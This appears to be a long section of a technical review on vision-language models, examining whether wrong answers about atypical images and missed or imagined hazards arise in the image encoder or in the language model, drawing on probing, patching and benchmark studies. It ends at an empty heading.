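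Wrong answers about visible things seem to arise more often because the language model fails to use the encoder's information than because the encoder fails to capture it. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, examined wrong answers about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. They trained a probe to detect whether the image tokens contained evidence for both the object and the correct property. By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

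Because a probe can be wrong, they also worked out a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present, m the share in which the probe finds nothing, and n the probability that it finds nothing when there is nothing to find. Errors without evidence alone contribute n(1 − μ) to m, so

m ≥ n(1 − μ), and therefore μ ≥ 1 − m / n

The researchers could not measure n, so they added noise to the object and used the rate at which the probe then found nothing as a substitute. This substitution is safe if the true n is at least as high as that rate, as they assume. The lower bounds were 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen.

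*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports a related failure in six models. On 83 examples where altering the image barely affected Qwen3-VL's answer, probes on each model's encoder distinguished altered images from originals with 72 to 79 per cent accuracy. The encoders' outputs therefore contained information about the change, but detecting that an image has changed requires less information than representing what the question asks about.

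If evidence is present but unused, directing the model to it should help. Veikherman and colleagues increased attention from the text to the object's image tokens, which corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors where their probe had found evidence and 12 per cent of the others. This supports their distinction between the two kinds of error, but about three quarters of the errors with supposedly usable evidence remained uncorrected.

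Their probe also read the image tokens inside the language model instead of the encoder's output, so some of the evidence it found may be knowledge the language model added. Adding noise does not rule this out, because noise also makes the object harder to recognise. Separating the two sources would require pictures of objects in unusual colours, since most things in ordinary photographs have their usual ones.

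## Unusual images, where expectation and evidence conflict

Atypical pictures help show whether an answer came from the picture or from general knowledge. Suppose a model is given a photograph of a three-legged dog and answers that it has four legs. If a probe can tell from V(I) that this dog has three, the encoder conveyed the evidence and the expectation of four legs overrode it later. If no probe can, the encoder may have represented the dog as more typical than it is, or it may have lost a small detail, as it might with any object.

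The wrong answer alone does not distinguish these cases. A language model that receives too little information about the legs has to guess, and the best guess for a dog is four. Probability theory makes this more exact. If E is the evidence in the encoder's output, the odds that the dog has three legs are

P(3 | E) / P(4 | E) = [P(E | 3) / P(E | 4)] · [P(3) / P(4)]

The first factor on the right is the strength of the evidence, and the second is the expectation. Suppose, for illustration, that one dog in a thousand has three legs. Evidence that favours three legs by 100 to 1 gives a 9 per cent probability that the dog has three legs, so "four" is still the better answer. Evidence of 10,000 to 1 raises that probability to 91 per cent. A model can therefore answer "four" either because its evidence is weak or because it gives too little weight to strong evidence.

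### Blue strawberries

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built Visual CounterFact, a set of atypical pictures. They started with objects that people associate with a particular colour, and had GPT-4o suggest more. For each of 575 objects, they found a photograph on a white background and changed the object's hue while keeping its texture and shading. They picked the new colour from those a vision-language model rated least likely for the object. Another 877 pictures reverse the usual relative sizes of two objects, for example showing a fly larger than a strawberry.

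The researchers asked three models what colour "this" strawberry is, where the correct answer is the colour in the image, and what colour "most" strawberries are, where the correct answer is the usual colour. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Question | Original colour | Altered colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | This | 82.1 | 81.7 |
| LLaVA-Next | Most | 84.2 | 37.9 |
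| Qwen2-VL | This | 85.2 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | Most | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro | This | 86.8 | 82.6 |
| Janus-Pro | Most | 84.5 | 43.3 |

When the question was about the picture, altering the colour lowered the models' scores by about four points at most. Their encoders must therefore have conveyed the altered colour in most cases, although the researchers did not examine the encoders. The models did much worse on questions about strawberries in general, because they often gave the colour in the picture. A blue strawberry on a white background is plainly blue, so these pictures were a less ambiguous test than the grey photographs, which models rarely described as grey.

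Golovanevsky and colleagues also used the logit lens to see which answer was ahead at each layer of the language model. When they asked LLaVA-Next what colour most strawberries are and showed it an altered one, the usual colour often gained probability in the middle to late layers, then fell behind the visible colour near the end. They describe this as a shift from memory to the picture. But the lead changed in 58 per cent of LLaVA-Next's colour examples, 25 per cent of Qwen2-VL's and 11 per cent of Janus-Pro's, so the description fits LLaVA-Next much better than the other two models.

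Their steering vector S is the average of the model's internal vectors for "this" questions minus the average for "most" questions, taken at the last position. On examples the model had got wrong, adding S at that position in several consecutive layers moved 90 to 94 per cent of colour answers from the usual colour to the visible one. Subtracting S moved 46 to 57 per cent the other way. For sizes, adding S moved 67 to 86 per cent of answers and subtracting it moved 28 to 52 per cent.

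S is an average over objects with many different altered colours, so it can hardly contain the colour of any one strawberry. When adding S changes "red" to "blue", the information that the strawberry is blue must come from the image tokens, which the encoder produces.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked for the parts of the language model that choose between an object's usual colour and the colour in the picture. They studied attention heads, the units within each attention layer that gather information from other positions. In five models, they found that less than 5 per cent of the heads strongly affected the choice. Disabling these heads changed 68 to 96 per cent of correct answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8 to 7.5 per cent of correct answers about the visible one. They conclude that models report what is in the picture by default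 and depend on these heads to answer from memory.

The contrast may be less sharp than it appears from these figures. The researchers identified the heads by comparing two questions about the same picture, so some heads may respond to the wording of the question. When they instead identified heads by comparing two pictures under the same question, disabling those heads changed between 2 and 41 per cent of answers about the visible colour.

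The study also used only pictures for which the model had answered both questions correctly, so it explains how a model retrieves a usual colour on request better than why a model would call a blue banana yellow. It covers only the last position in the language model and leaves out the encoder.

### Lions without manes

For *VISaGE*, Frank and Allaway (2025) didn't alter pictures but used image search to find 1,601 pictures of exceptions to general rules, such as a lioness (lions have manes) and a three-legged cat (cats have four legs). They matched these with the same number of typical pictures and asked about the category ("Do lions have manes?") or the individual ("Does this lion have a mane?").

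The questions separate two expectations. The first, which Frank and Allaway call a pragmatic prior, is that the picture and the question belong together and both matter. It should mislead a model when a question about lions in general comes with a picture of a lioness. The second, a semantic prior, is that what is true of lions in general is true of the one in the picture. It should mislead a model when the question is about the pictured lioness.

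Across the eleven models, average accuracy on questions about the category fell from 82 per cent with typical pictures to 39 per cent with pictures of exceptions, although the right answer is the same for both. On questions about the individual, it fell only from 79 to 71 per cent. Typical pictures also lowered accuracy when they didn't match the question: on questions such as "Do lionesses have manes?", accuracy averaged 73 per cent with a matching picture and 60 per cent with a picture of a typical lion. Frank and Allaway conclude that the pragmatic prior has the stronger effect, which agrees with the results for "most" strawberries.

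The smaller drop, on questions about the individual, is hard to interpret because the right answer was always yes for typical pictures and no for exceptions. A tendency to answer yes would therefore produce the same drop as an expectation about lions. LLaVA-Next's accuracy fell from 91 per cent on typical pictures to 53 per cent on exceptions, and it also did poorly on general questions whose answer was no. Four other models did better on the exceptions, which is consistent with a tendency to answer no. Frank and Allaway suggest instead that these models treat the question as a hint that the picture is unusual.

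They did not examine the encoders, but for one model, SmolVLM2, they estimated how much the picture and the words each contributed to the answer. The picture's share was larger for exceptional animals than for typical ones, so the encoder's output may have differed between the two groups. However, the two sets of photographs came from different sources, which could also explain the difference.

### Altered familiar objects in 2025 and 2026

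Models do much worse when they count the parts of an altered object. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added a third leg to birds, a fifth leg to mammals and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and made similar changes to flags and game boards. Five leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05 per cent, and only 2.12 per cent for animals' legs. About three quarters of all their answers matched the usual number or familiar pattern.

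Two tests cover newer models. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) generated 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) altered clothing, everyday objects and brain scans as well as counts. Their prompts mentioned what is usually true before asking about the picture, to make the test harder.

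The table compares the scores, in per cent.

| Test | Models | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures | Did the researchers examine encoders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025 | Average of five | 100 | 17.1 | Yes, for leg counts |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 | No |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 | No |
| Alzahrani and colleagues, 2026 | Average of 16 | 91.6 | 49.5 | No |
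| Alzahrani and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 47.5 | No |
| Alzahrani and colleagues, 2026 | People | 98.9 | 97.5 | |

Newer models still have great difficulty with altered objects. The rise from 17 to nearly 50 per cent does not measure progress, because the tests used different pictures. Vo, Dang and colleagues report that GPT-5 did about as badly on their pictures as earlier models had, yet it scored 46.7 per cent on Sun and colleagues' test. One leg added to four is also harder to notice than two extra tails. The multiple-choice format of *CounterCount* explains little of the difference, since models still averaged 46.8 per cent when they had to supply the number themselves.

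The *CounterCount* scores also come from models with reasoning switched off. Switching it on in four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points. The best score without reasoning was 64.6 per cent, from the open model Gemma-4-31B. More capable models were available by late 2026, so the best current systems may do better.

Models overlooked missing parts more often than added ones, giving the usual number for 64 to 67 per cent of the pictures with a part removed but only 22 to 36 per cent of those with a part added. An extra tail adds patches that look like a tail. No single patch of a three-legged dog shows that a leg is missing, so to detect this the model has to compare the whole animal with what it has learned about dogs.

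### An encoder that makes odd things look typical

One explanation for these failures is that the encoder smooths oddities towards the typical. As a simple picture of this, let V_f be the output that a perfectly faithful encoder would give for the three-legged dog, and V_t its output for the same dog with four legs. A smoothing encoder would produce

V = (1 − λ) · V_f + λ · V_t

With λ = 0, the encoder is faithful, and with λ = 1, it gives the same output for both dogs. With λ = 0.8, the difference between the two outputs is a fifth of its size at λ = 0. A linear probe might still detect this difference, so a high probe score rules out complete smoothing but not partial smoothing.

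Encoders represent what is typical, as the colour probes on grey pictures showed. But in those experiments the visible colour was much easier to decode than the typical colour, so the typical colour does not seem to replace the visible one.

The effect of the background also fits the smoothing explanation. When Vo, Dang and colleagues removed or greatly changed the background of their pictures, average accuracy rose from 17 to 38 per cent. The encoder could be making the vectors for a logo's stripes more typical because the surrounding patches show a sports shoe. However, the background could have the same effect later, by helping the language model to recognise the brand and recall its usual number of stripes.

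Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted and found a smaller effect, a 4.3-point rise in accuracy. They also replaced names such as "parrot" in the question with "animal". This made almost no difference, so they infer that the bias must come from the visual side. But if the image tokens already identify a parrot, the language model can recall that parrots have two wings without reading the name. The result shows only that the name in the question does not trigger the recall.

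Activation patching could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers could run the encoder on the shoe with and without its background, then copy only the vectors for the stripes from the run without the background into the run with it. If the model then counted correctly, the background must have affected how the encoder represented the stripes.

*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* comes closest to direct evidence of blurred differences. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) measured directions for colours and shapes in three models and found that the models made more errors, or were less confident, when the directions overlapped more. They also found that the models compress differences between shades of the same colour. This could make two reds harder to tell apart, but it would not make a blue strawberry look red. The compression may not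 come from the encoder, because they measured it inside the language model.

A better test of smoothing would compare familiar animals with invented ones that have no usual number of legs. Researchers could remove a leg of the same size and shape from each animal and measure how much the encoder's output changes. If the output consistently changed less for familiar animals, the encoder would be smoothing. Equal changes would suggest that any failure to represent the missing leg was an ordinary loss of detail.

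### A language model that overrules the picture

The other explanation is that the encoder conveys the oddity but the language model fails to use it. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues compared the two explanations in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), using Visual CounterFact to test ten models. By the last layer, the visible colour scored higher than the usual one for 58 to 96 per cent of the altered pictures, depending on the model. If poor vision caused the failures, the visible colour should have been harder to read in the remaining cases.

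Poor vision did not explain why the models sometimes failed to favour the visible colour. Linear probes a tenth of the way through the language model recovered that colour almost equally well whether the model went on to favour it or not. In most models, the distance between the internal vectors for an altered picture and those for the original also differed little between successes and failures. In LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, the distance was smaller for failures, as poor vision would predict, but in the 13-billion-parameter version it was larger.

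These probes read the language model's vectors instead of V(I), but the language model's knowledge of bananas would not lead it to add blue. Information about the altered colour must have come through the encoder, so for colour there is strong evidence that the language model overrides information from the image.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then copied internal vectors from the run on the original picture into the run on the altered one. Copying the whole sequence changed 60 to 84 per cent of answers from the visible colour to the usual one. In most models, copying only the image tokens changed nearly as many answers, while copying only the text tokens changed almost none. This suggests that the colour information was still mainly in the image tokens at the layers they tested. But replacing all the image tokens amounts to swapping the picture, so the result does not explain why some answers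 go wrong.

The main evidence on counts comes from Vo, Dang and colleagues, who report that linear probes of image encoders recovered the number of an animal's legs with 95.26 per cent accuracy. These encoders must belong to open models, since the internal vectors of the five models in their main test are not public. An image generator added all the extra legs, and editing can leave traces. If the probes learned to detect those traces, their accuracy would overstate how well the encoders represent legs.

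*CounterCount* gives indirect evidence for the same explanation. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention from the last position to the altered parts was 35 per cent higher when the answer was right than when it was wrong. In Gemma-3-4B, it was 20 per cent higher. Alzahrani and colleagues then increased attention to those parts in 14 models. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points on average, even though they reported the best of twelve settings for each model. The gain shows that some of the evidence was available but unused. It is too small to show that unused evidence explains most of the errors, but increasing attention may be a poor way to get the models to use that evidence.

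Enlarging the relevant part of a picture should help if the encoder has lost detail. Sun and colleagues found that crops and enlarged views improved the answers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect on the answers of several open models or made them worse. Lost detail may therefore explain some of the errors made by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The lack of improvement in the open models suggests that their difficulty arises after the image is encoded.

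### When expectation helps

On unaltered pictures, a model with a strong expectation can answer correctly even if it counts poorly. In *CounterCount*, accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69 per cent with two parts to 20 per cent with seven or more. Accuracy on unaltered pictures showed no such decline, because a model that recognises a spider can answer "eight" without counting its legs.

Expectation is also useful when the picture contains little evidence. In a photograph taken from the side, only three of a dog's legs may be visible because one is behind another, but "four" is still nearly always the right answer to how many legs the dog has. As a picture becomes more blurred, the evidence factor in the formula approaches 1, and the best answer depends more on what is usual.

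Expectations should carry less weight where exceptions are more common. If half the dogs in a collection had three legs, the evidence of 100 to 1 in the earlier example would give a 99 per cent probability that the dog had three legs, instead of 9 per cent. Expectations should therefore carry less weight in a system that inspects products for faults than in one that describes holiday photographs, though noticing that something is odd is a different task from judging whether it is dangerous.

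Warning models about altered images improves their accuracy only slightly. When Alzahrani and colleagues told models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw, average accuracy on the altered images rose from 49.5 to 53.8 per cent. People scored 97.5 per cent without the warning and 97.8 per cent with it.

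## Hazards that are missed and hazards that are imagined

Recognising danger takes conceptual knowledge as well as a picture. For example, a model may see where a worker is standing but need to know about excavators to recognise that the spot is dangerous. A model can miss a real hazard or warn of one that isn't there, and either error may start in the image encoder or at a later stage.

### Dangers that depend on the request

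Some dangers depend on what someone plans to do. A photograph of a cracked helmet is harmless, and so is a request to wear the white helmet on the bench for a bike ride, but following the request is dangerous if the white helmet is the cracked one.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues built a test, SSU-Bench, from such combinations. In 57 text pairs, only one word of the request changes. With a picture of a railing at a cliff edge, for example, it is safe to stand "behind" the railing but not "beyond" it. In 60 image pairs, only one region of the picture changes, such as when a traffic light turns red or the sweet on a child's saucer becomes a detergent pod. The changed region covers a median of 2.65 per cent of the image, and every pixel outside it is identical. Two people checked that each picture and each request was harmless on its own.

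Each image pair also has a perception question about the changed region, such as whether the item on the saucer is a detergent pod. If a model answers correctly but calls the saucer safe, it recognised the pod but missed the danger. The table gives the results for the image pairs.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with both perception answers right (of 60) | 51 | 48 | 48 |
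| Pairs with both safety verdicts right (of 60) | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Unsafe images judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of these, hazard recognised when asked | 19 | 30 | 12 |
| Safe images judged unsafe | 8 | 8 | 22 |

The models judged 78 unsafe images safe, and in 61 of these cases they answered the perception question correctly. In 54 of the 61, the model also correctly answered no for the safe version of the picture, so a habit of answering yes does not explain the correct answers. Two newer models, Gemma-4-26B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, recognised the hazard in 25 of 32 and 22 of 24 misses respectively.

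Answering a perception question is easier than noticing a hazard unprompted, because the model is told what to look for. But V(I) is the same for both questions, so if a model can tell the pod from a sweet when asked, V(I) must also have contained the information to distinguish them when the model called the saucer safe. A few correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but guessing would get both answers right for only about 15 of the 60 pairs.

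### From the hazard to the verdict

The researchers traced the safety verdict through the language model using activation patching and the recovery measure described earlier. In the early layers, the decisive information was in the changed word or the changed region. Copying only the region's image tokens from the safe run restored 34 to 57 per cent of the difference between the verdicts, depending on the model. Copying the same number of random image tokens restored at most 2 per cent. Copying all the image tokens restored 79 to 90 per cent, so the encoder had spread some of the evidence to tokens outside the region.

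In the middle layers, the information appeared in the text after the image (the request and some formatting tokens). It reached the last position, where the model produces its answer, between 54 and 70 per cent of the way through the layers. Copying the last position restored 1 to 3 per cent of the difference before that point and 91 to 96 per cent after it.

Attention knockout confirmed this route through the text. Blocking attention from the last position to the image tokens left at least 92 per cent of the gap between the scores for safe and unsafe pictures, while blocking attention from the text after the image to those tokens left only 24 to 56 per cent. In Salazar and colleagues' study of object recognition, by contrast, the last position normally got information directly from the image tokens. The answers to the perception questions also depended on the route through the text, so it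 is not specific to safety.

A single direction largely determines the verdict at the layer where it reaches the last position. The researchers computed this direction separately for the text pairs and the image pairs by subtracting the average vector for unsafe inputs from the average for safe ones. The two directions were almost the same (a cosine of 0.92), and each could change the verdicts on the other kind of pair. Removing the direction from five neighbouring layers left at most 28 per cent of the gap between verdicts, while removing random directions left at least 92 per cent.

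The models answered "yes" for safe combinations, so the researchers tested whether the direction only favoured the answer "yes" by reversing the instruction so that "yes" meant unsafe. Adding the original direction still pushed the verdict towards safe, which was now "no", in all 65 pairs for Qwen2.5-VL and 45 of 47 for Gemma-3. InternVL3 could not follow the reversed instruction well enough for the test.

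The direction also affects ordinary conversation. When the researchers pushed the models towards "unsafe" without asking for a verdict, the share of answers containing a warning rose from 42–53 per cent to 60–82 per cent. Gemma-3, which had called the cracked helmet a good choice, now told the user not to wear it. But half of the pictures in this test were safe, so some of the extra warnings may have been false alarms.

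These models therefore represent danger in much the same way whether a word or a picture indicates it. This is good evidence that conceptual knowledge acts on visual information, but this happens in the language model, well after the encoder has processed the image.

### Where recognised hazards get lost

To find out why models miss hazards they can recognise, the researchers compared the missed pairs with pairs that the same models judged correctly. In the tokens of the changed region, the difference between the safe and unsafe pictures was just as large in both groups. In the text tokens after the image, the difference for missed hazards was only 9 to 20 per cent as large as for correctly judged pairs. It rose to 75 to 85 per cent when the models were asked the perception question about the same pictures instead of the safety question. The image tokens contained the information, but little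 of it reached the text tokens when the question was about safety.

Attention from that text to the changed region was also lower in the missed cases. In Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, it was low for the safe version of the picture too, so attention seems to depend more on the scene and the request than on the hazard. For example, a request to wear a white helmet may lead the model to find the helmet without checking it for cracks.

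The researchers then tried to strengthen this weak step. They estimated how far each image token would push the text towards "unsafe" if the text attended only to that token. They then multiplied the text's attention weights for the top tenth of tokens by 32 before normalising the weights. They chose these settings using half of the pairs and tested them on the other half.

This recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards. (The other two of the 61 were pairs where the model had also called the safe picture unsafe.) Lowering the threshold for a warning recovered 18, steering the last position towards "unsafe" recovered 14, and increasing attention to all image tokens recovered 12. The method caused new false alarms on 15 of 142 safe pictures, and the lower threshold caused 12, so the method's advantage does not come mainly from extra caution.

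The same settings also helped on MSSBench, an existing test with 600 pairs of less closely matched pictures. The number of pairs judged correctly rose from 107 to 137 for Qwen2.5-VL, from 72 to 187 for InternVL3, and from 191 to 290 for Gemma-3, which is still less than half of the pairs.

All of these interventions reran only the language model on stored image tokens, so recovering the 32 hazards required no change to V(I). For the other 27, the encoder's output also contained the information, but this method did not get the model to use it.

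*Beyond Behaviour* (2026) reports a similar gap between internal signals and behaviour in vision-language-action models, which control robots. The researchers showed three such models videos in which a hazard develops into visible harm. As the harm appeared, the vectors in the models' vision and language parts became unusual compared with those for calm frames. Controlling for movement and changes in appearance reduced this effect to about a third of its original size, so most of it was a response to movement and visual change. In most tests, the robots' first response was to move towards the danger.

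### Workers who are nowhere near the excavator

False alarms can also make a safety system useless, because people learn to ignore it or switch it off. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, studied false warnings that an excavator might strike a worker, using 355 pairs of edited construction photographs. Each pair shows the same excavator, worker and background, but the worker stands near the machine in one photograph and far from it in the other. The typical distance was 0.79 times the excavator's size in the near photographs and 2.23 times in the far ones.

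The prompt asked whether the worker was inside the machine's operating zone, or close enough to it to be in danger, and the model had to answer "HAZARD" or "SAFE". Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "HAZARD" for about 85 per cent of the near pictures and 74 per cent of the far ones, so distance made little difference to its answers. Even in the quarter of far pictures where the worker was furthest away, it answered "HAZARD" 66 per cent of the time. InternVL3.5-8B answered "HAZARD" for all 710 pictures.

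Linear probes could recover the worker's position from both language models. Zhou always held out both pictures of a pair together and scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen near picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen far one (0.5 is chance). The probes reached 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL, while the models' own hazard scores reached only 0.68 and 0.63.

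In Qwen's image encoder, the same kind of probe reached only about 0.70. The probe averaged the vectors over all patches, which removes much of the information about where things are. The language model may have put the relation between worker and machine into a form that is not lost in averaging. It cannot have added the relation from general knowledge of building sites, because that knowledge does not reveal where this worker is standing.

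### An offset and a shift

Zhou describes the false alarms with a simple equation. S is the score for "HAZARD" minus the score for "SAFE", and the model warns when S is above 0:

S = b + Δr

Here r is 0 for a far worker and 1 for a near one. The offset b is the average score with a far worker, and Δ is how much the score rises when the worker moves close. Another term, omitted here, covers variation between pictures.

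For Qwen, b was 0.68 and Δ was 0.62. With a far worker, S averages 0.68, a 66 per cent probability of "HAZARD". With a near worker, S averages 0.68 + 0.62 = 1.30, or 79 per cent. Moving the worker closer raises the score, as it should, but the model answers "HAZARD" both times. If b were −0.31 and Δ stayed the same, the scores would be −0.31 and 0.31, and both answers would be right. For InternVL, b was 8.03 and Δ only 1.03, so moving the worker could not change the answer.

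Subtracting a constant from every Qwen score, which is the same as raising the threshold for a warning, helps only a little because the offset varies greatly from scene to scene. Qwen gave the near picture the higher score in 79 per cent of pairs, but a far worker in one scene often scored higher than a near worker in another. The best single threshold gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on near and far pictures) of 64.8 per cent.

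Qwen's offset depends on the worker's presence. When the worker was removed from the same scenes, Qwen answered "HAZARD" for only 11 per cent of them. Adding a worker far from the excavator raised its score by 1.48, and moving that worker close raised it by a further 0.62. For InternVL, the increases were 3.26 and 1.03. Zhou infers that the presence of both a worker and an excavator affects the models' scores more than the distance between them.

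The ratio between these increases is weaker evidence than it appears, because a sensible judge would also score an empty site much lower, as there is no one for the machine to hit. Suppose a judge gave scores of −8 for no worker, −2 for a far one and 2 for a near one. Adding a far worker would raise the score by 6 and moving the worker closer would raise it by only 4, yet every answer would be correct. Qwen's average score becomes positive as soon as a worker appears anywhere in the scene, which is stronger evidence.

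The combination of worker and machine only partly explains InternVL's answers. The model answered "HAZARD" for every scene that no longer contained the worker, and for 52 per cent of ordinary photographs that showed a worker but no excavator. A question about danger on a building site seems almost enough to produce a warning. The study did not trace the offset to training data, so it may come from a general tendency to warn as well as from a learned association.

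InternVL raised false alarms in Zhou's test, but the previous version of the model missed 39 of 60 hazards on SSU-Bench. The versions, pictures and instructions differ, but the results suggest that whether a model warns of a hazard depends heavily on how the question is framed. In SSU-Bench, the user made an everyday request, while Zhou's prompt described an inspection and named the danger.

### Attempts to remove the false alarms

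Zhou found no single component responsible for Qwen's false alarms. Zhou disabled the eight attention heads whose attention to the image differed most between near and far pictures. This reduced the difference between near and far scores by about 11 per cent but left the far scores unchanged. Steering against a direction that distinguished false alarms from correct answers changed accuracy on far pictures by 0.3 percentage points. Disabling another group of heads seemed to reduce false alarms, but it lowered the scores for near and far workers almost equally, so raising the threshold would have worked as well. None of the 101 single-neuron interventions tested selectively removed false alarms.

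One correction, which used the position probe to decide when to steer the model, did better than changing the threshold. The system steered the model towards "SAFE" only when the probe indicated that the worker was far away. Specificity, the share of far pictures that the model correctly classifies as safe, rose to 0.58. Sensitivity, the share of near pictures that it correctly classifies as hazardous, was 0.78. Adjusting the threshold to reach the same sensitivity gave a specificity of 0.36.

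The improvement from 0.36 to 0.58 is measured against a recalibrated model. The original model had a specificity of 0.22 and a sensitivity of 0.86 in this set-up, so the correction also caused some additional misses. The same steering without the gate did about as well as changing the threshold, which indicates that the gain came from using the worker's position. None of the corrections changed InternVL's answers, because its offset was too large.

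The probe alone had a balanced accuracy of 74.6 per cent, against 67.5 per cent for the corrected model, so for these pictures it would be simpler to use the probe and ignore the language model's answer. But on 140 unedited photographs that all contained workers and excavators, the probe scored 0.52, close to chance. On the same photographs, Qwen recognised 93 per cent of the violations but judged only 11 per cent of the safe scenes to be safe.

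Zhou concludes that the models encode where the worker is but fail to use that information. This conclusion is well supported only for the edited pictures. In real photographs, with several workers, partly hidden machines and varied viewpoints, the models may also fail to represent the relation clearly. Training a new probe on real photographs would help settle this.

### Warnings that ignore the arrangement of things

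Other studies find the same tendency to judge danger by which objects are present instead of how they are arranged. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) describes models that call a laboratory hazardous because it contains a biohazard waste container, although the container is dangerous only if stored improperly. Models did better after listing the objects in the scene and how they were related. The researchers take this as a sign that the models already have the relevant safety knowledge but can use it more easily after describing the scene's structure.

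*HazardArena* (2026) tested models as safety judges for robots. Given only a picture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged every scene, safe or unsafe. Given only a description of the robot's task, it flagged every unsafe scene and 30 per cent of the safe ones. Given both, it flagged 87 per cent of the unsafe scenes and 15 per cent of the safe ones. Adding the picture mainly led the model to rule out dangers that the description suggested.

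A model that always warns will be right about every hazardous picture, so Li and Liu (2026), in *EviSafe*, tested whether models stop warning when the evidence of danger is edited out of an unsafe example's text or picture. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, warned about or refused the original and then accepted the safe version in only 30 to 58 per cent of cases. The failures include hazards that the model missed in the original as well as warnings that persisted after the edit.

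### When the encoder is the weak point

Most hazards in SSU-Bench were recognisable, but its perception questions concerned fairly clear objects, so this result may not hold elsewhere. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests models on videos of household robots doing unsafe things. In scenes with minor risks, Qwen3-VL-30B overlooked relevant objects at a rate of 65.5 per cent and GPT-5.1 at a rate of 48.0 per cent. In the most dangerous scenes, the objects were easier to see and faulty reasoning became more common. *EgoSafe* (2026), which tests models on first-person video, found that poor lighting and camera movement were the most damaging kinds of simulated noise. These results do not show whether the encoders lost the information or the language models failed to use it.

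Camouflaged text gives better evidence about the encoder. On social media, people sometimes hide an abusive or threatening word in an innocent-looking picture so that automatic moderation will miss it. In *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used AI models to generate more than 4,500 such posts in three categories. In the category hardest for models, people who knew there was a hidden word found it 95.75 per cent of the time. None of the 12 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it in more than 2.1 per cent of the posts. Most of the models could read nearly all the same words in plain black print.

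A larger language model did not help. Qwen2.5-VL read 0.5 per cent of the hidden words with 7 billion parameters and 0.6 per cent with 72 billion. Adding three worked examples to the larger model's prompt made no difference either. One would expect this if the encoder does not provide the word in a form the language model can use.

Li and colleagues then froze the language model and trained only the image encoder, using 500 posts from each category. In the hardest category, the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL read 89.3 per cent of the hidden words and classified 87.6 per cent of the posts as harmful, up from 30.9 per cent. Since the language model's weights had not changed, it must already have contained the knowledge that such messages were harmful and lacked only the hidden word.

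The researchers also trained the encoder's early, middle and late layers separately. Training only the early layers worked almost as well as training the whole encoder, and much better than training only the middle or only the late layers. Maps of which image areas influenced the output are consistent with this result. They show that after training, the early layers responded to larger parts of the picture, which should make it easier to recognise a word that spans the whole image.

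Here, training signals passed through a language model and clearly changed what the encoder computes. But the encoder learned to detect a visual pattern, and nothing suggests that it learned what makes a message harmful. The researchers also did not try training the language model with the encoder frozen, so the original V(I) may have contained the hidden words in a form that the language model could have learned to read. Shrinking the pictures made the hidden words easier to read for models without this training, which suggests that the original encoder was partly capable of the task.

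### Odd or dangerous

Conceptual knowledge can also produce false alarms when a model mistakes something unusual for a threat. In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) call a scene hazardous if normal interaction with something in it could cause immediate harm, and anomalous if something in it is out of place. They assembled 610 generated pictures of scenes that were only hazardous, only anomalous, both or neither, and tested six models on them, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

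The models found most of the hazards but also gave many false warnings. With a plain prompt, GPT-4.1 recognised 95 per cent of the hazardous pictures, but 31 per cent of its warnings were wrong. Gemini 3 Flash did best overall after seeing four examples, but it still got 23 per cent of the labels wrong, counting each picture's hazard and anomaly labels separately. Its precision and recall imply error rates of about 16 per cent for hazards and 31 per cent for anomalies, so anomalies were harder to judge. The human annotators also disagreed more often about anomalies.

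Indukuri and colleagues conclude that models often mistake oddness for danger. Their examples support this, and their scores are compatible with it, but they do not report how many false warnings came from odd pictures and how many from ordinary ones. If harmless odd scenes produced no more warnings than ordinary ones, the models would just be too cautious in general.

In one example from an earlier set of pictures, a model mistook ketchup on a person for blood. The encoder may have failed to capture the difference in colour and texture, or the language model may have produced the more alarming interpretation. A perception question about the stain would not fully separate these explanations, because the language model might answer "blood" again. A probe trained on V(I) to distinguish ketchup from blood would be more informative.

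Asking about oddness and danger separately seems to help. On the earlier set of 200 pictures, accuracy across the models was significantly higher with the new prompt than with one that asked only whether a scene was safe or dangerous. However, the new prompt also defined "hazard" and "anomaly", which may account for some of the gain. Adding examples to the new prompt made results on this set worse.

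### Matching failures to remedies

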